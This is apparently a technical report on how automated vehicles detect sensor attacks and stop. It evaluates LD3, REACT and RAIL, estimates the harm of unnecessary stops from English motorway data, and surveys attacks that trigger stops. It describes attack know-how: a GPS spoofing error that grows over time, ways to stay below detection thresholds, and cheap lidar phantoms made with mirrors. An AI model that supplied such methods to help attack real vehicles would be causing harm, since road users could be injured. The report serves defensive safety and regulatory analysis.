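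Stopping distance also determines whether a straight stop is safe. A vehicle whose heading is one degree off moves 0.4 metres sideways while stopping from 50 km/h, but 2.8 metres while stopping from 130 km/h, enough to leave its lane. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a vehicle that drove straight for 163 metres would end up about 13 metres off course. A straight stop needs the least information, but it is suitable only at low speed or when the vehicle has completely lost track of the lane.

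ISO describes the aim of the manoeuvre as the safest achievable stop, not the quickest, so the vehicle may brake gently and adjust its course while stopping. Collision-avoidance braking systems keep running in parallel and also use perception, so a ghost vehicle that appears during a gentle stop could still cause hard braking.

### LD3, a system that detects an attack and stops in lane

LD3 (Lane Detection based Lateral-Direction Localization attack Defense) detects attacks and responds by stopping the vehicle in its lane. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a defence against FusionRipper, an attack that uses forged satellite signals to push a vehicle sideways out of its lane.

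The target vehicle estimates its position by combining satellite signals, lidar and motion sensors. This normally limits the effect of a false satellite position, but when the other sources are uncertain, the vehicle relies more heavily on the satellites. The attacker can't predict when that will happen, so in FusionRipper they begin with a constant sideways error of, say, 0.3 metres and wait for the vehicle to drift. They then multiply the error by about 1.3 every second. If the software places the vehicle too far left, it steers right, so the vehicle moves in the opposite direction to the false reading.

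#### How LD3 detects the attack

Many ordinary cars use a camera to find the lane markings and keep to the middle. Driverless vehicles don't generally locate themselves this way, because it gives their position in the lane but not on the map. Satellite spoofing therefore doesn't affect camera-based lane detection, which LD3 uses as an independent check.

At each moment *i*, LD3 calculates two distances from the lane's centre line: *F*ᵢ from the combined position and a map, and *L*ᵢ from the camera. It then updates a running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic, starting from *S*₀ = 0:

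*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + |*F*ᵢ − *L*ᵢ| − *b*)

LD3 raises an alarm when *S*ᵢ exceeds a threshold *τ*. The allowance *b* stops small everyday differences from adding up. Shen and colleagues set *b* to 0.6 metres and *τ* to 0.1 metres. A difference of more than 0.7 metres therefore causes an alarm at once, one of 0.65 metres causes an alarm at the third reading, and one of 0.6 metres never does. At 20 readings a second, three readings take no more than 0.15 seconds.

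Shen and colleagues tested LD3 on 562 simulated attacks added to recordings of real drives, 344 on local roads and 218 on highways. Without a defence, the FusionRipper attack succeeded in over 98% of cases. LD3 detected all 562 attacks before the vehicle touched a lane line and raised no false alarms on the same recordings without an attack. The average deviation at the alarm was under 0.5 metres in each recording, although two attacks on one highway had brought the vehicle close to the line by then because the error grew so fast between readings. SAVIOR, the older detector based on physical laws, did little better than guessing on these drives.

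The alarm probably came earlier in the tests than it would on the road. Shen and colleagues added the false deviation to the combined position and subtracted it from the camera's reading, so a deviation of 0.36 metres produced a difference of 0.72 metres between the two and triggered an alarm. But a real vehicle would steer until its combined position seemed to be back at the centre, leaving a difference of only about 0.36 metres. Its alarm might not come until it was 0.6 or 0.7 metres off centre, and on the highways tested the wheels reached the line at 0.7 metres.

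The false-alarm result of 0% says little about long periods of driving, for three reasons:

- All 562 attacks come from four recordings, and many start moments apart in the same drive. They share much of the same clean driving, so they are far from 562 independent tests.
- Shen and colleagues chose recordings in which the positioning software ran stably, left out stretches without lane markings, and selected *b* and *τ* using the same recordings.
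- The distances are short. In a separate test at night, LD3 raised no false alarms over a route of about 25 kilometres. That is statistically compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one false alarm every 8 kilometres.

LD3 still needs testing in roadworks, where old and temporary markings may disagree with each other and with the map. It already copes with the confusing markings at lane splits by relying on the nearer of the two detected lines and taking the lane's width from the map.

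LD3 switches off where the map shows no markings, as at many junctions. This is a limited weakness, because the attacker can't choose where FusionRipper takes effect. Only 15 of the 1,813 attack starting points that Shen and colleagues analysed led to a successful attack on an unmarked stretch.

#### How LD3 stops the vehicle

After an alarm, LD3 plans a path along the centre of the current lane and brakes at 4 m/s². Shen and colleagues rejected pulling over because a vehicle that doesn't know its position can't find the roadside safely. Stopping in lane also leaves the attacker the least time to act.

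The vehicle still has to steer while it brakes, and LD3 doesn't assume that the camera is right. An attacker could have caused the alarm by tampering with the road markings. LD3 therefore combines both readings and gives less weight to whichever has recently been further from the centre line. It assigns each an uncertainty:

*U*(position) = *λ*√(Σ*F*/Σ*L*) + (1 − *λ*)*P*(position)

*U*(lane) = *λ*√(Σ*L*/Σ*F*) + (1 − *λ*)*P*(lane)

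Here Σ*F* and Σ*L* are the total sizes of the recent deviations, *P* is each source's reported uncertainty, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, then gives more weight to the source with the lower uncertainty. If the position readings have deviated four times as much as the camera readings and *λ* is 1, the uncertainties are 2 and 0.5, and the camera gets about four times the weight.

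A large deviation doesn't always mean that a source is wrong. Suppose an attack has already moved the vehicle half a metre off centre, while the false position still shows it in the centre. The camera correctly measures the larger deviation but gets less weight as a result. LD3 avoids this problem against FusionRipper because the attack's error keeps growing, but an attacker who held the error steady after the alarm might do better.

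On the recordings, every vehicle stopped within its lane, though four of the 562, all on highways, touched or crossed a line on the way. A simpler version that detected the same attacks and braked, but kept steering by the false position, shows most clearly why the steering matters. On one highway, more than 75% of attacks still pushed it beyond the attacker's goal of 1.9 metres off centre. Stops from highway speed took about 7 seconds, long enough for an error growing by a factor of 1.3 each second to become six times as large. Both versions detected every attack and would have passed a rule that counted only alarms, so a test of a detection requirement has to measure where the vehicle ends up.

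Shen and colleagues also ran LD3 in a driving simulator, where the vehicle's steering affected what its camera saw next. In four scenarios, each repeated ten times, LD3 always stopped the vehicle in its lane. The vehicle's average maximum deviations were between 0.43 and 0.69 metres, less than the 0.75 to 1 metre at which it would have touched a line. The simpler version stopped across a line or hit a kerb or lane divider. These results are a better guide than the recordings to how early the alarm has to come, though each scenario used the same recorded attack.

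#### Adaptive attacks and the real vehicle

An attacker who knows LD3's settings can try to stay just below the threshold. Shen and colleagues calculated that this attacker could move the vehicle 0.7 metres without an alarm, or up to 1.29 metres by exploiting a rare, large error in the camera's reading. They regard this as a success for LD3 because FusionRipper needs a larger deviation to force a vehicle off the road. But 1.29 metres would take the vehicle well over the lane line on a highway, and a regulator might reasonably count that as a harmful error. The larger figures assume unrealistically precise control, and the running total would soon trigger an alarm for any difference above 0.6 metres, but a steady difference of 0.6 metres could continue indefinitely without one.

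In the other adaptive test, the attacker used a patterned patch on the road to mislead the camera. While the vehicle was stopping, its average deviation was at most 0.08 metres, and it never touched a line. The test used the average of 40 earlier attacks, which probably smoothed out the most extreme ones. It also began after the alarm, so it doesn't show whether a road patch could set off the alarm and make an LD3 vehicle stop. Shen and colleagues did not test simultaneous attacks on the position and the camera. They argue that coordinating the two would be very hard, since the attacker has to lay the patch without knowing where the satellite attack will take effect.

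The final demonstration used a full-size test vehicle on a marked lane in a parking lot. With LD3, the vehicle strayed by an average of 0.27 metres at 2 m/s and 0.36 metres at 4 m/s, and stopped within 0.1 metres of the centre. Without LD3, it drifted more than 2 metres before the team stopped it by remote control. The team ran the LD3 attack test three times at each speed, and injected the false position into the software instead of broadcasting forged signals. The lane lines came from a map and the vehicle's true position, not from a camera. The demonstration therefore shows that a real vehicle can carry out the manoeuvre, but doesn't test the detector. The deviation at the alarm is also uncertain, because the conference version of Shen and colleagues' paper gives about 0.5 metres, while the extended version gives 0.07 and 0.02 metres.

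### Responses that scale with confidence

LD3 has only two states, normal driving and an emergency stop. A graded response could start mildly and strengthen as the evidence or the danger increases. For example, a vehicle at 130 km/h that gets a weak warning could brake gently, at 2 m/s², to 80 km/h. This would take 7 seconds and reduce the distance it needs to stop from 163 metres to 62. If the warning is false, the vehicle speeds up again without having stopped on a highway, where a stationary vehicle is a hazard. But 7 seconds is as long as a full highway stop in the LD3 tests, so this approach suits a possibly misread sign better than a rapidly growing position error.

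#### REACT

REACT, the 2024 system by Hamad and colleagues, chooses from 33 general responses to cyberattacks, including using redundant information, restarting or isolating a component, and switching to a safe mode. It scores the harm an attack could do to safety, finances, operation and privacy, and adds a score for the vehicle's speed. It also scores each response's benefits and the loss of availability and performance it would cause. It then picks a response whose loss scores lower than the attack's impact. In the version Hamad and colleagues prefer, it picks the one of these with the greatest benefit.

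After responding, REACT uses the detector to check whether the attack has stopped. If it hasn't, REACT lowers the benefit score of the response it tried and chooses again. This is useful in a moving vehicle only if the first response leaves enough time for another. The slowest method took an average of 30 milliseconds to choose a response, and a vehicle at 130 km/h travels about a metre in that time.

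Hamad and colleagues tested REACT on an attack that manipulated the front camera and affected acceleration at 70 km/h. REACT chose safe mode, but the test involved no driving, so it doesn't show what safe mode would mean for a car at that speed. Raising the speed from 0 to 100 km/h increased the attack's impact score from 200 to 300 but didn't change REACT's response. The choice depended more on scores that experts had assigned in advance than on what the vehicle was doing.

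REACT also assumes that every alarm is correct. A natural change would be to multiply the attack's impact by the probability that the alarm is genuine. An attack with an impact of 200 would then count as 200 if that probability was 100%, but only 2 if it was 1%. A response with a cost of 10 would be allowed in the first case but not the second. The probability is difficult to estimate because it depends on how common attacks are as well as how good the detector is.

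#### RAIL

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a more gradual system called RAIL. It monitors whether the vehicle is following its planned curve, how soon it might hit something, and whether its lidar data looks unusual. Each check gives a risk *r* between 0 and 1, and RAIL combines them into a single score:

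risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3*r*₁)(1 − 0.4*r*₂)(1 − 0.3*r*₃)

When the score exceeds 0.3, RAIL selects a protective action, such as limiting speed, braking more or correcting the steering. It blends this action with the command from the normal driving software, giving the protective action more weight as the risk increases. A human can override the result at any time.

Wasif and colleagues say one strong warning is enough to raise the score, but their weights limit how much. If only the lidar check warns, even at full strength, the score is exactly 0.3 and doesn't exceed the threshold. With all three checks at full strength, the score reaches only 0.71, so it isn't the probability of an attack. Blending the normal software's command with the protective action can also produce a command worse than either. If the software steers left around an obstacle and the protective action steers right, an equal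 mixture sends the vehicle straight into it.

In a simulator, Wasif and colleagues created a false lidar object 4 metres ahead of the vehicle for 5 seconds at a time. With RAIL, 11% of attacked trips ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 20% for the best alternative. When attackers altered the steering and acceleration commands instead, the figures were 34% and 62%. RAIL clearly helped, but a 34% failure rate under attack would be unacceptable on a real road. With RAIL, the vehicle averaged 23 km/h in normal driving, a speed from which it can stop in 5 metres, so the results are weak evidence about faster roads. The attackers also did not adapt to RAIL, whereas someone who knew the formula could try to keep the score just under 0.3.

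A graded response needs a limit on how long the vehicle may stay in an intermediate state. Otherwise, an attacker who triggers repeated weak warnings could keep it driving slowly, with perception that may be unreliable, for the rest of the trip. A rule could require the vehicle to start a minimal-risk manoeuvre if it does not resolve the warning within a set time.

### When a stopped vehicle may drive on

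Under ISO 23793-1, a vehicle that has started a minimal-risk manoeuvre can't automatically return to normal driving. A temporary stop within the operational design domain doesn't count as such a manoeuvre, so a vehicle that slows or pauses while it checks a weak warning can carry on by itself once the warning clears. After a full manoeuvre, EU rules require self-checks or an operator to confirm that the cause has gone before the vehicle resumes normal driving.

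A lack of alarms is poor evidence that an attack is over, because the attacker may have paused. In the RAIL experiment, the false objects returned every 30 seconds, with 25 quiet seconds in between. A vehicle that drove off after 20 seconds without an alarm would meet the next false object about five seconds later. Hamad and colleagues list a fixed time and the restoration of security as possible conditions for ending a response, but a fixed time should never be enough by itself against an attacker.

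What should count as enough depends on the information that the attack affected:

- **An altered sign.** An operator can look at the sign, tell the vehicle what it means, and let it continue with the patch still in place.
- **A false position.** The vehicle should confirm its position from a source that the attacker hasn't affected, such as lidar measurements of nearby buildings. It should also keep ignoring satellite signals until it has left the area.
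- **A blinded or disturbed sensor.** The sensor should pass a self-check and agree with the others about the objects in view. If it doesn't, the vehicle needs a technician or has to finish the trip within the limits of its remaining sensors.

The common condition for resuming the journey is that the vehicle can perceive well enough for the next part of it. This is a better test than whether the cause of the alarm has gone, because that test would strand a vehicle beside a sign with an adversarial patch and might let a vehicle set off when an attacker had only switched off a laser for a moment.

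Who confirms the alarm depends on who is available. A driver can see the road directly and take over manually. A passenger in a driverless taxi may not know how to drive and can't tell from the back seat whether the vehicle's position is correct, so a remote operator should decide. The operator needs at least one piece of evidence from a source other than the suspect sensor. Another camera may be enough to check a sign, but checking the vehicle's position might require a roadside camera, a second vehicle or someone at the scene.

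The restart can also happen in steps. EU rules already let an operator request that a stopped vehicle move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. At that speed it can stop in about 35 centimetres, so the vehicle and the operator can check at very little risk whether it moves as expected. If it does, it can return to normal speed. If the alarm sounds again, the vehicle should stay stopped until someone has checked it, because repeated automatic restarts would let an attacker stop it repeatedly.

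## The harm done by unnecessary stops

Most unnecessary stops hurt nobody. The danger depends mainly on how hard the vehicle brakes, where it stops and how long it stays there. No regulator publishes crash rates for vehicles that stopped after a false attack alarm, so the best substitute is data on ordinary breakdowns. In England in 2024, about one in every 1,800 recorded stops in a live motorway lane (a lane open to traffic) led to an injury crash.

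### Collisions with a vehicle standing in a live lane

England has unusually good figures on stops in live lanes because some of its motorways have no hard shoulder. On these "all-lane-running" motorways, drivers in trouble have to reach a lay-by called an emergency area or stop in a live lane, and roadside radar detects stopped vehicles. The *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, by the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, counts 25,512 live-lane stops on these motorways in 2024.

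National Highways, the company that runs the roads, publishes the crash figures in its *Road Safety Performance Overview*. All-lane-running motorways carried 11.8 billion vehicle miles in 2024. For every 100 million miles, there were 0.12 injury collisions with stopped vehicles, and these killed or seriously injured 0.07 people. That is about 14 collisions and 8 people killed or seriously injured in the year, or one collision per 1,800 stops and one such casualty per 3,100.

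By comparison, 12.9 people were killed or seriously injured per billion vehicle miles on all the company's motorways in 2024, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026). One stop in a live lane therefore carries about the same risk of death or serious injury as driving 25,000 miles on a motorway.

Collisions with stopped vehicles are rare but severe. From 2020 to 2024 they accounted for 4.1% of injury collisions on England's main roads and 7.2% of deaths and serious injuries. On all-lane-running motorways, every 100 collisions with a stopped vehicle killed or seriously injured about 59 people, compared with 23 for every 100 other collisions.

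| Road type | Injury collisions with stopped vehicles | People killed or seriously injured in them |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional motorway | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| All-lane-running motorway | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Dual-carriageway A-road | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Single-carriageway A-road | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The table gives rates per 100 million vehicle miles for 2020 to 2024. Each rate depends on both how often vehicles stop and how dangerous each stop is, so the rates alone can't show that a stop on an A-road is more dangerous than one on a motorway.

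#### How far the estimate could be wrong

Fourteen collisions is so few that chance alone could produce anything from 8 to 24 in a year with the same underlying risk, or between one per 3,300 stops and one per 1,100. The rate in 2023 was higher, at about one collision per 1,100 stops, based on 27,112 stops. Roadworks also affected up to 43% of the all-lane-running network in 2024. They slowed traffic, which probably prevented some crashes, but contractors had to switch off much of the radar.

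The number of stops is uncertain too. National Highways tests its radar by checking 24 hours of camera footage from each stretch of all-lane-running motorway. In 2025 the testers confirmed 926 stops across the whole network. An earlier analysis found that 77% of stops were in emergency areas. If the other 23% were in live lanes, there would be about 210 live-lane stops a day, or 78,000 a year, three times the number recorded in 2024. The risk per stop would then be nearer one in 5,500. Some of the 14 collisions may also have happened outside live lanes, which would reduce the risk further.

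Stopped cars with drivers are an imperfect model for automated vehicles. A driver with a failing engine can often coast into the slowest lane, whereas an automated vehicle that brakes in its own lane may stop in the fastest one. However, an automated vehicle can switch on its hazard lights before it slows down and report its position immediately.

#### The value of a quick warning

Reporting a stop immediately could save lives, because warning other drivers makes a live-lane stop survivable. When radar detects a stopped vehicle, overhead signs can warn approaching traffic, and an operator can close the lane. In the 2025 tests, the radar detected 85% of stops, after 16.2 seconds on average. If a vehicle arrives in that lane every three seconds, five will reach the obstruction before the alert. Without radar, the delay can be much longer. Garage Wire's *Breakdowns 216% more dangerous on smart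 motorways, Highways England data shows* describes a 2016 report in which operators watching cameras took an average of 17 minutes to spot a live-lane breakdown on one stretch of the M25.

National Highways estimated from its 2024 tests that radar reduces the risk from a live-lane stop by 57.8%. Without radar, the same stop would then be about 2.4 times as dangerous, and roughly one in 760 such stops would lead to an injury crash. The 57.8% figure comes from a risk assessment, not crash counts, and National Highways warns against drawing conclusions yet from the recent fall in collisions.

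The 216% in Garage Wire's headline is also a risk rating. It compares live-lane breakdowns on all-lane-running and conventional motorways, and it dates from before most of the network had radar. Such ratings often combine an event's likelihood with its severity, so this one can't safely be used as the risk of a single stop.

A stopped vehicle remains an obstacle even after a warning. In December 2025, traffic officers took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds to reach a stopped vehicle. A driver who has stopped to check a noise can leave before then, and 76% of all stops in the 2023 tests lasted five minutes or less. A driverless vehicle that needs an operator or a technician may stay longer, so more traffic has to pass it.

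### Stopping outside the live lanes

A hard shoulder is safer than a live lane but still dangerous. National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake* (2024) attributes one in 18 motorway deaths between 2018 and 2022 to a vehicle entering, leaving or standing on a hard shoulder. No deaths resulted from vehicles using emergency areas, which are set back from the traffic.

There are far fewer emergency areas than miles of hard shoulder, so we would expect fewer deaths there. But the 2025 tests imply about 260,000 emergency-area stops a year. Even if drivers made only half that many a year from 2018 to 2022, five years without a death would put the rate below one death per 200,000 stops, with 95% confidence.

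Dividing collisions by reported breakdowns probably overstates the risk on conventional motorways, because breakdowns there are under-reported. Bodyshop Magazine's *Breakdowns on smart motorways exceed conventional ones* gives 110,229 reported breakdowns in one year on motorways without smart technology. At the average collision rate for 2020 to 2024, that would be one injury collision per 1,600 breakdowns, which makes a breakdown with a hard shoulder available look slightly more dangerous than a stop in a live lane. In *Statistics in media reports are not a reliable indicator* (2025), National Highways points out that smart motorways have technology to find stopped vehicles and other roads don't. Many drivers who stop on a hard shoulder and leave again are never counted.

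### Collisions while the vehicle is braking

A stop can cause a crash before the vehicle comes to rest. Rear-end collisions make up 45% of injury collisions on England's main roads and 35% of deaths and serious injuries. However, many happen in queues, and the figures don't show how often the vehicle in front braked for no reason.

The risk depends heavily on how hard the vehicle brakes. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 130 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The gap between them shrinks by 9 metres if the vehicle in front brakes at 4 m/s², and by 54 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s². A driver following one second behind has a gap of 36 metres, which is enough only in the first case. The 4 m/s² limit that EU rules set as a target therefore does a lot to protect following traffic, as long as drivers behind are paying attention.

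#### Phantom braking

Cars that brake for objects that aren't there provide some real-world evidence. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. At that point, NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries. If the complaints were a random sample of such events, no crashes in 354 would mean that fewer than about 1% of the events lead to a crash, with 95% confidence.

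Owners' complaints to NHTSA are not a random sample. Owners may report the most frightening events and ignore brief ones, and a driver hit from behind may report the crash to an insurer but not to NHTSA. Still, there is evidence of actual harm. A similar investigation of automatic emergency braking in Hondas had grown by 2024 to cover nearly 3 million vehicles and dozens of alleged crashes.

Phantom braking is a perception or planning failure, not a designed fallback. The car brakes for a hazard it has wrongly detected, and usually isn't meant to stay stopped. The driver can end the braking early by pressing the accelerator. A driverless vehicle that stops after a false attack alarm has nobody to do this, so an error that would frighten a Tesla driver could leave the driverless vehicle stationary in the road, obstructing traffic.

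### When the manoeuvre itself causes harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

The pullover was a designed fallback. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and therefore moved the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still. The first stop was necessary, but the harm came from the second manoeuvre, which relied on false information about the crash. A vehicle that pulls over while someone is manipulating its perception also relies on false information.

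Human drivers have trouble pulling over too. In the 2023 radar tests, 25% of stops in places of relative safety involved what National Highways calls "injudicious manoeuvres", such as swerving into an emergency area from the second lane. These manoeuvres affected other drivers' safety, although the analysis doesn't include the number that ended in a crash. An automated vehicle could avoid most of them by planning further ahead, but it would then drive for longer with perception that may be unreliable.

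### Blocked roads, emergency services and passengers

The delay a stop causes depends on how much traffic there is. On a four-lane motorway where each lane can carry 1,800 vehicles an hour, blocking one lane leaves capacity for 5,400. If only 5,000 vehicles an hour arrive, no lasting queue forms. If 6,600 arrive, the queue grows by 1,200 an hour, or 20 a minute, and contains 400 vehicles after 20 minutes. If the lane then reopens, the queue shrinks by 600 an hour and takes another 40 minutes to clear. The total delay is about 200 vehicle-hours. If the lane reopens after 10 minutes instead, the total is only 50, because the queue is half as long and lasts half the time.

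Twenty minutes is a realistic duration. The AA's *Smart motorway lanes closed for more than a month due to breakdowns* covers about 2,200 breakdowns on the M3, and a month of closures divided among them averages roughly 20 minutes each. The AA's president also says that tailbacks grow by a mile a minute. That seems far too fast, because 20 extra vehicles a minute across four lanes would lengthen the queue by about 150 metres.

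On city streets, delays can be more serious than collisions. Traffic is slower and drivers expect to find delivery vans and buses standing in the road, but a single stopped car can block a narrow street or a junction. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases in 2023 in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people such delays harm. The average harm could be close to zero, but severe on the few occasions when an ambulance is behind the stopped vehicle.

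Passengers in a stopped vehicle can either stay in it or walk through traffic, and walking can be more dangerous on a fast road. England's main roads had 157 pedestrian casualties in 2024, 26% more than in 2023, though the published total doesn't show how many had got out of a stopped vehicle. People in a driverless taxi have no driver to tell them what to do, so the operator needs to be able to speak to them.

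#### San Francisco, December 2025 and July 2026

A power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a vehicle sometimes asks remote staff to confirm what it should do. Waymo said afterwards that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests had delayed the answers. Waiting for confirmation was a designed fallback, but it caused a loss of service when too many vehicles used it at once.

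On 4 July 2026, Waymo vehicles stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks apparently ran out of battery power and stopped in the road, some of them in junctions full of pedestrians. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo employees and local authorities, including the fire department, needed several hours to remove them. The article relies partly on social media videos and does not give the number of vehicles.

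The July stoppage was a loss of service, arguably after a planning failure, since a fleet operator could have anticipated the traffic and withdrawn vehicles with low batteries. No alarm triggered the stoppage, but it is relevant to attack detection because a dead battery and a false alarm have similar consequences when the vehicle can't restart by itself. Stops can also multiply. In July, stationary traffic drained the batteries, the dead vehicles made the traffic worse, and other vehicles then had to wait longer on their remaining charge.

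### Why simultaneous stops do more harm

A fleet usually runs the same software in every vehicle, so a faulty update, a map error or unusual lighting could cause false alarms in many vehicles at once. The average false alarm rate is the same whether the resulting stops are spread out or simultaneous. For example, a fleet might have 1,000 vehicles in continuous service, each averaging one false alarm per 10,000 hours. If the alarms are independent, one vehicle stops about every 10 hours. If they share a single cause, no vehicle stops for about 10,000 hours, more than a year, and then all 1,000 stop together.

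The harm is greater in the second case. Other traffic can normally drive around one stopped vehicle, but not around two that stop side by side. If each lane of a two-lane street independently has a 5% chance of being blocked at a given place, the chance that both are blocked is 0.25%. Doubling the number of stopped vehicles raises these chances to 10% and 1%, so a full blockage becomes four times as likely. Closing a street also sends its traffic into other streets, where vehicles may have stopped.

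Recovery also takes longer when many vehicles stop at once. Suppose a crew needs 10 minutes to clear a vehicle. Fifty stops spread over a year block the road for a total of 500 vehicle-minutes. If all 50 vehicles stop at once, each of five crews has to clear ten vehicles one after another, and the last ones wait 100 minutes. The total is then 2,750 vehicle-minutes, 5.5 times as much, even if the crews can travel freely. In July the crews first had to get through the traffic jam. Remote operators can become a bottleneck in the same way, as they did in December.

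The event that stops the vehicles may also disable the equipment that protects them. The Office of Rail and Road counted 207 power outages affecting all-lane-running motorways in 2025, and notes that one outage can affect several pieces of roadside equipment. Many outages have little or no effect on drivers. But a power cut that stopped a fleet and switched off the radar and warning signs would remove the protection assumed in the estimate of one injury crash per 1,800 stops.

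A regulator that limits only the average rate of unnecessary stops would therefore miss much of the danger. It could also limit the number of vehicles stopped in one area at the same time. Operators could help meet this second limit by introducing software updates gradually and by having enough staff to restart or remove vehicles when a shared fault stops many at once.

### Harm per stop by road type

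The table below covers a single vehicle that stops unnecessarily and doesn't include the extra harm of simultaneous stops. Only the first row uses measured numbers of both crashes and live-lane stops. The A-road figures are guesses, scaled from the first row for the difference in collision rates and assuming that vehicles stop as often per mile as on all-lane-running motorways. The city figures assume that injury crashes are about a fifth as frequent as on an all-lane-running motorway and that one in five causes a death or serious injury. They could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

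| Where the vehicle stops | Injury crashes | People killed or seriously injured | Delay to other traffic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live motorway lane with radar | 1 per 1,800 stops; plausible range 1,100 to 5,500 | 1 per 3,100 stops | None when quiet; about 200 vehicle-hours for 20 minutes when busy | Casualties calculated from measured counts; delay from a worked example |
| Live motorway lane without radar | 1 per 760 stops | 1 per 1,300 stops | As above, or longer | Guess, using National Highways' risk assessment |
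| Motorway emergency area | Unknown | Fewer than 1 death per 200,000 stops; serious injuries unknown | Usually little | No deaths is measured; the number of stops is a guess |
| Motorway hard shoulder | Unknown, probably lower than in a live lane | Unknown; linked to 1 in 18 motorway deaths | Usually little | Share of deaths measured; risk per stop is a guess |
| Dual-carriageway A-road | 1 per 800 stops | 1 per 1,700 stops | Similar to a motorway, with fewer lanes left open | Guess |
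| Single-carriageway A-road | 1 per 800 stops | 1 per 2,200 stops | Can block one direction completely | Guess |
| City street | 1 per 10,000 stops | 1 per 50,000 stops | Minutes to hours; may block emergency vehicles | Guess; long blockages reported in San Francisco |

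## Attackers who trigger stops on purpose

A detection requirement gives attackers a new way to stop an automated vehicle, because anything that sets off the attack detector may also stop the vehicle. But people can already stop these vehicles in other ways, some of which need only a traffic cone. The requirement therefore makes the problem worse only if setting off the detector is cheaper, safer for the attacker or easier to repeat than those methods, or works in more dangerous places.

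An attacker can cause a triggered stop in three ways:

- **A false hazard.** The vehicle detects an obstacle that isn't there and brakes for it.
- **Over-cautious planning.** The vehicle perceives ordinary objects correctly, but its planner stops for them needlessly.
- **An attack alarm.** The detector registers manipulation and the vehicle stops in response, even if nothing appears to be in its way.

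Vehicles without an attack detector are already exposed to false hazards and over-cautious planning. Only the attack alarm depends on the requirement.

### False hazards

Zhang and colleagues traced how a false lidar object can make a vehicle brake if lidar outweighs the other sensors when they disagree. Two experiments published in 2025 stopped real vehicles this way, both running the open-source driving system Autoware.

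In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used about $60 worth of mirrors to redirect a self-driving car's laser pulses, so that its lidar registered an object in empty space. Autoware's detector labelled the largest phantom a vehicle, with 74% confidence. The car was travelling at 8 km/h and stopped in every successful attack. In some mirror arrangements, the phantom appeared only when the car was a few metres away, so the car braked abruptly.

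In a simulator, the same kind of phantom made a car brake from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the vehicle behind ran into it. The car decelerated at about 7 m/s², well above the EU target of 4 m/s² for minimal-risk manoeuvres. The crash depended on how slowly the simulated follower reacted, so it doesn't show how often such crashes would happen. Still, the result suggests that stopping gently after an attack alarm could be less dangerous to following traffic than emergency braking for a phantom.

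In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues fired laser pulses from the roadside to create a false wall in lidar data. A vehicle driving itself at 15 km/h stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there throughout the attack. The team also injected about 1,000 false points into the lidar data of a car travelling at 60 km/h, when the false wall was 20 to 30 metres ahead. The driving software, Autoware, was not controlling that car, so the test did not show directly that a self-driving vehicle would brake hard at that speed; that is an inference. Sato and colleagues describe their equipment as costly, and newer lidars that randomise the timing of their pulses block this attack.

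An attacker might want to cause a traffic jam rather than a crash. *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025) names congestion as a possible aim. However, the attacks it describes hide objects from the vehicle, which is more likely to cause a collision than a stop. The evidence that attackers could deliberately cause congestion still comes mainly from experiments that stopped one vehicle at a time.

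### Over-cautious planning

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied how ordinary objects can stop a vehicle even when its perception is correct. They call this semantic denial of service. The planner makes an overly conservative driving decision instead of a normal one, and the vehicle fails to complete its trip or completes it much less well. It may brake sharply, stop permanently, or give up a turn or lane change it needs to make. "Semantic" means that the error is in the driving decision, while the program itself does not crash or freeze.

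The attacker in this study can use only things that look harmless, such as boxes beside the road, parked bicycles, pedestrians or another car. Blocking the lane doesn't count as an attack, because the vehicle should stop for an obstacle in its way.

#### How PlanFuzz finds unjustified stops

To test for unjustified stops, Wan and colleagues needed a definition of when stopping is wrong. They used planning invariants, each of which combines a driving situation, limits on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the vehicle should maintain while the objects stay within those limits. For example, a vehicle following its lane should keep going if every stationary object is outside the lane. For a set of objects *O*, the rule for lane following has this form:

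(every *x* in *O* satisfies *C*(*x*)) → not Stop

Here *C*(*x*) is the limit for that type of object. For example, a moving pedestrian must stay off the road and show no intention of entering the vehicle's path. The researchers wrote invariants for eight driving situations, based on common driving norms and a driver's handbook.

Their program, PlanFuzz, then searches for arrangements of objects that satisfy the limits but still make the vehicle stop or give up its manoeuvre:

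1. It takes a moment from a simulated drive in which the vehicle behaves normally.
2. It adds random objects and moves any that break the limits to the nearest permitted position.
3. It runs the planner and measures how close the planner's calculations come to the unwanted decision.
4. It keeps the arrangements that come closest, alters and recombines them, and repeats the process. It ends when the planner breaks the invariant or 100 rounds bring no improvement.

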